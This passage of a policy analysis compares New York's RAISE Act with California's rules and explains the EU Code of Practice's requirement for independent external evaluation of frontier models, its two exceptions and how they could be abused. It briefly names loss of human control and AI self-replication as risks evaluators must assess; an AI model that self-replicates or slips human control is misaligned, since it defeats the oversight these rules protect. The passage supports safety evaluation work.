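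New York kept or added some rules that are stricter than California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Large developers must file a statement of ownership and pay a fee before they build or operate a frontier model in the state. This is a form of registration, since the state does not judge the model before accepting the statement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicts that safety advocates will keep pressing for audits in both states.

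### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so GPT-4 would probably have been covered. The act requires these developers to evaluate their models but lets them use their own staff. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the act. Developers that do not sign the code can show compliance in other ways.

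Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test each new model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They must carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. Under the code, every assessment must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The code lists self-replication as one possible source of loss of control.

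The code also requires much of what GPT-4's testers lacked:

- Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and access to its internal calculations where appropriate.
- They should have enough time, and the code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- The tests should match the effort that a realistic attacker would make, using tools, prompts and fine-tuning.
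- The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs without their permission.

DLA Piper (2025) noted that this requirement for outside evaluation remained despite earlier discussions about removing it. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of another. Both had co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in 2020 and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in 2023. This overlap links the code to the earlier proposals more clearly than anything known about the drafting of Biden's order does.

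Under one of the two exceptions to the requirement, a developer can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or was on sale before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no known differences that make it more dangerous. This avoids repeating expensive tests after every small update. But if a developer compared each model only with the last one, small increases could add up, as they did when OpenAI compared successive versions of GPT-2.

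The other exception applies if the developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception is realistic, because few organisations can do this work. But it is the easier of the two to abuse, because a company could offer unattractive terms and report that nobody suitable had applied.

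Even when outsiders do the tests, the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. If the model does not, the signatory must add safeguards and assess it again. The AI Office receives the signatory's framework and its report on the model, so officials can at least compare the decision with the criteria.
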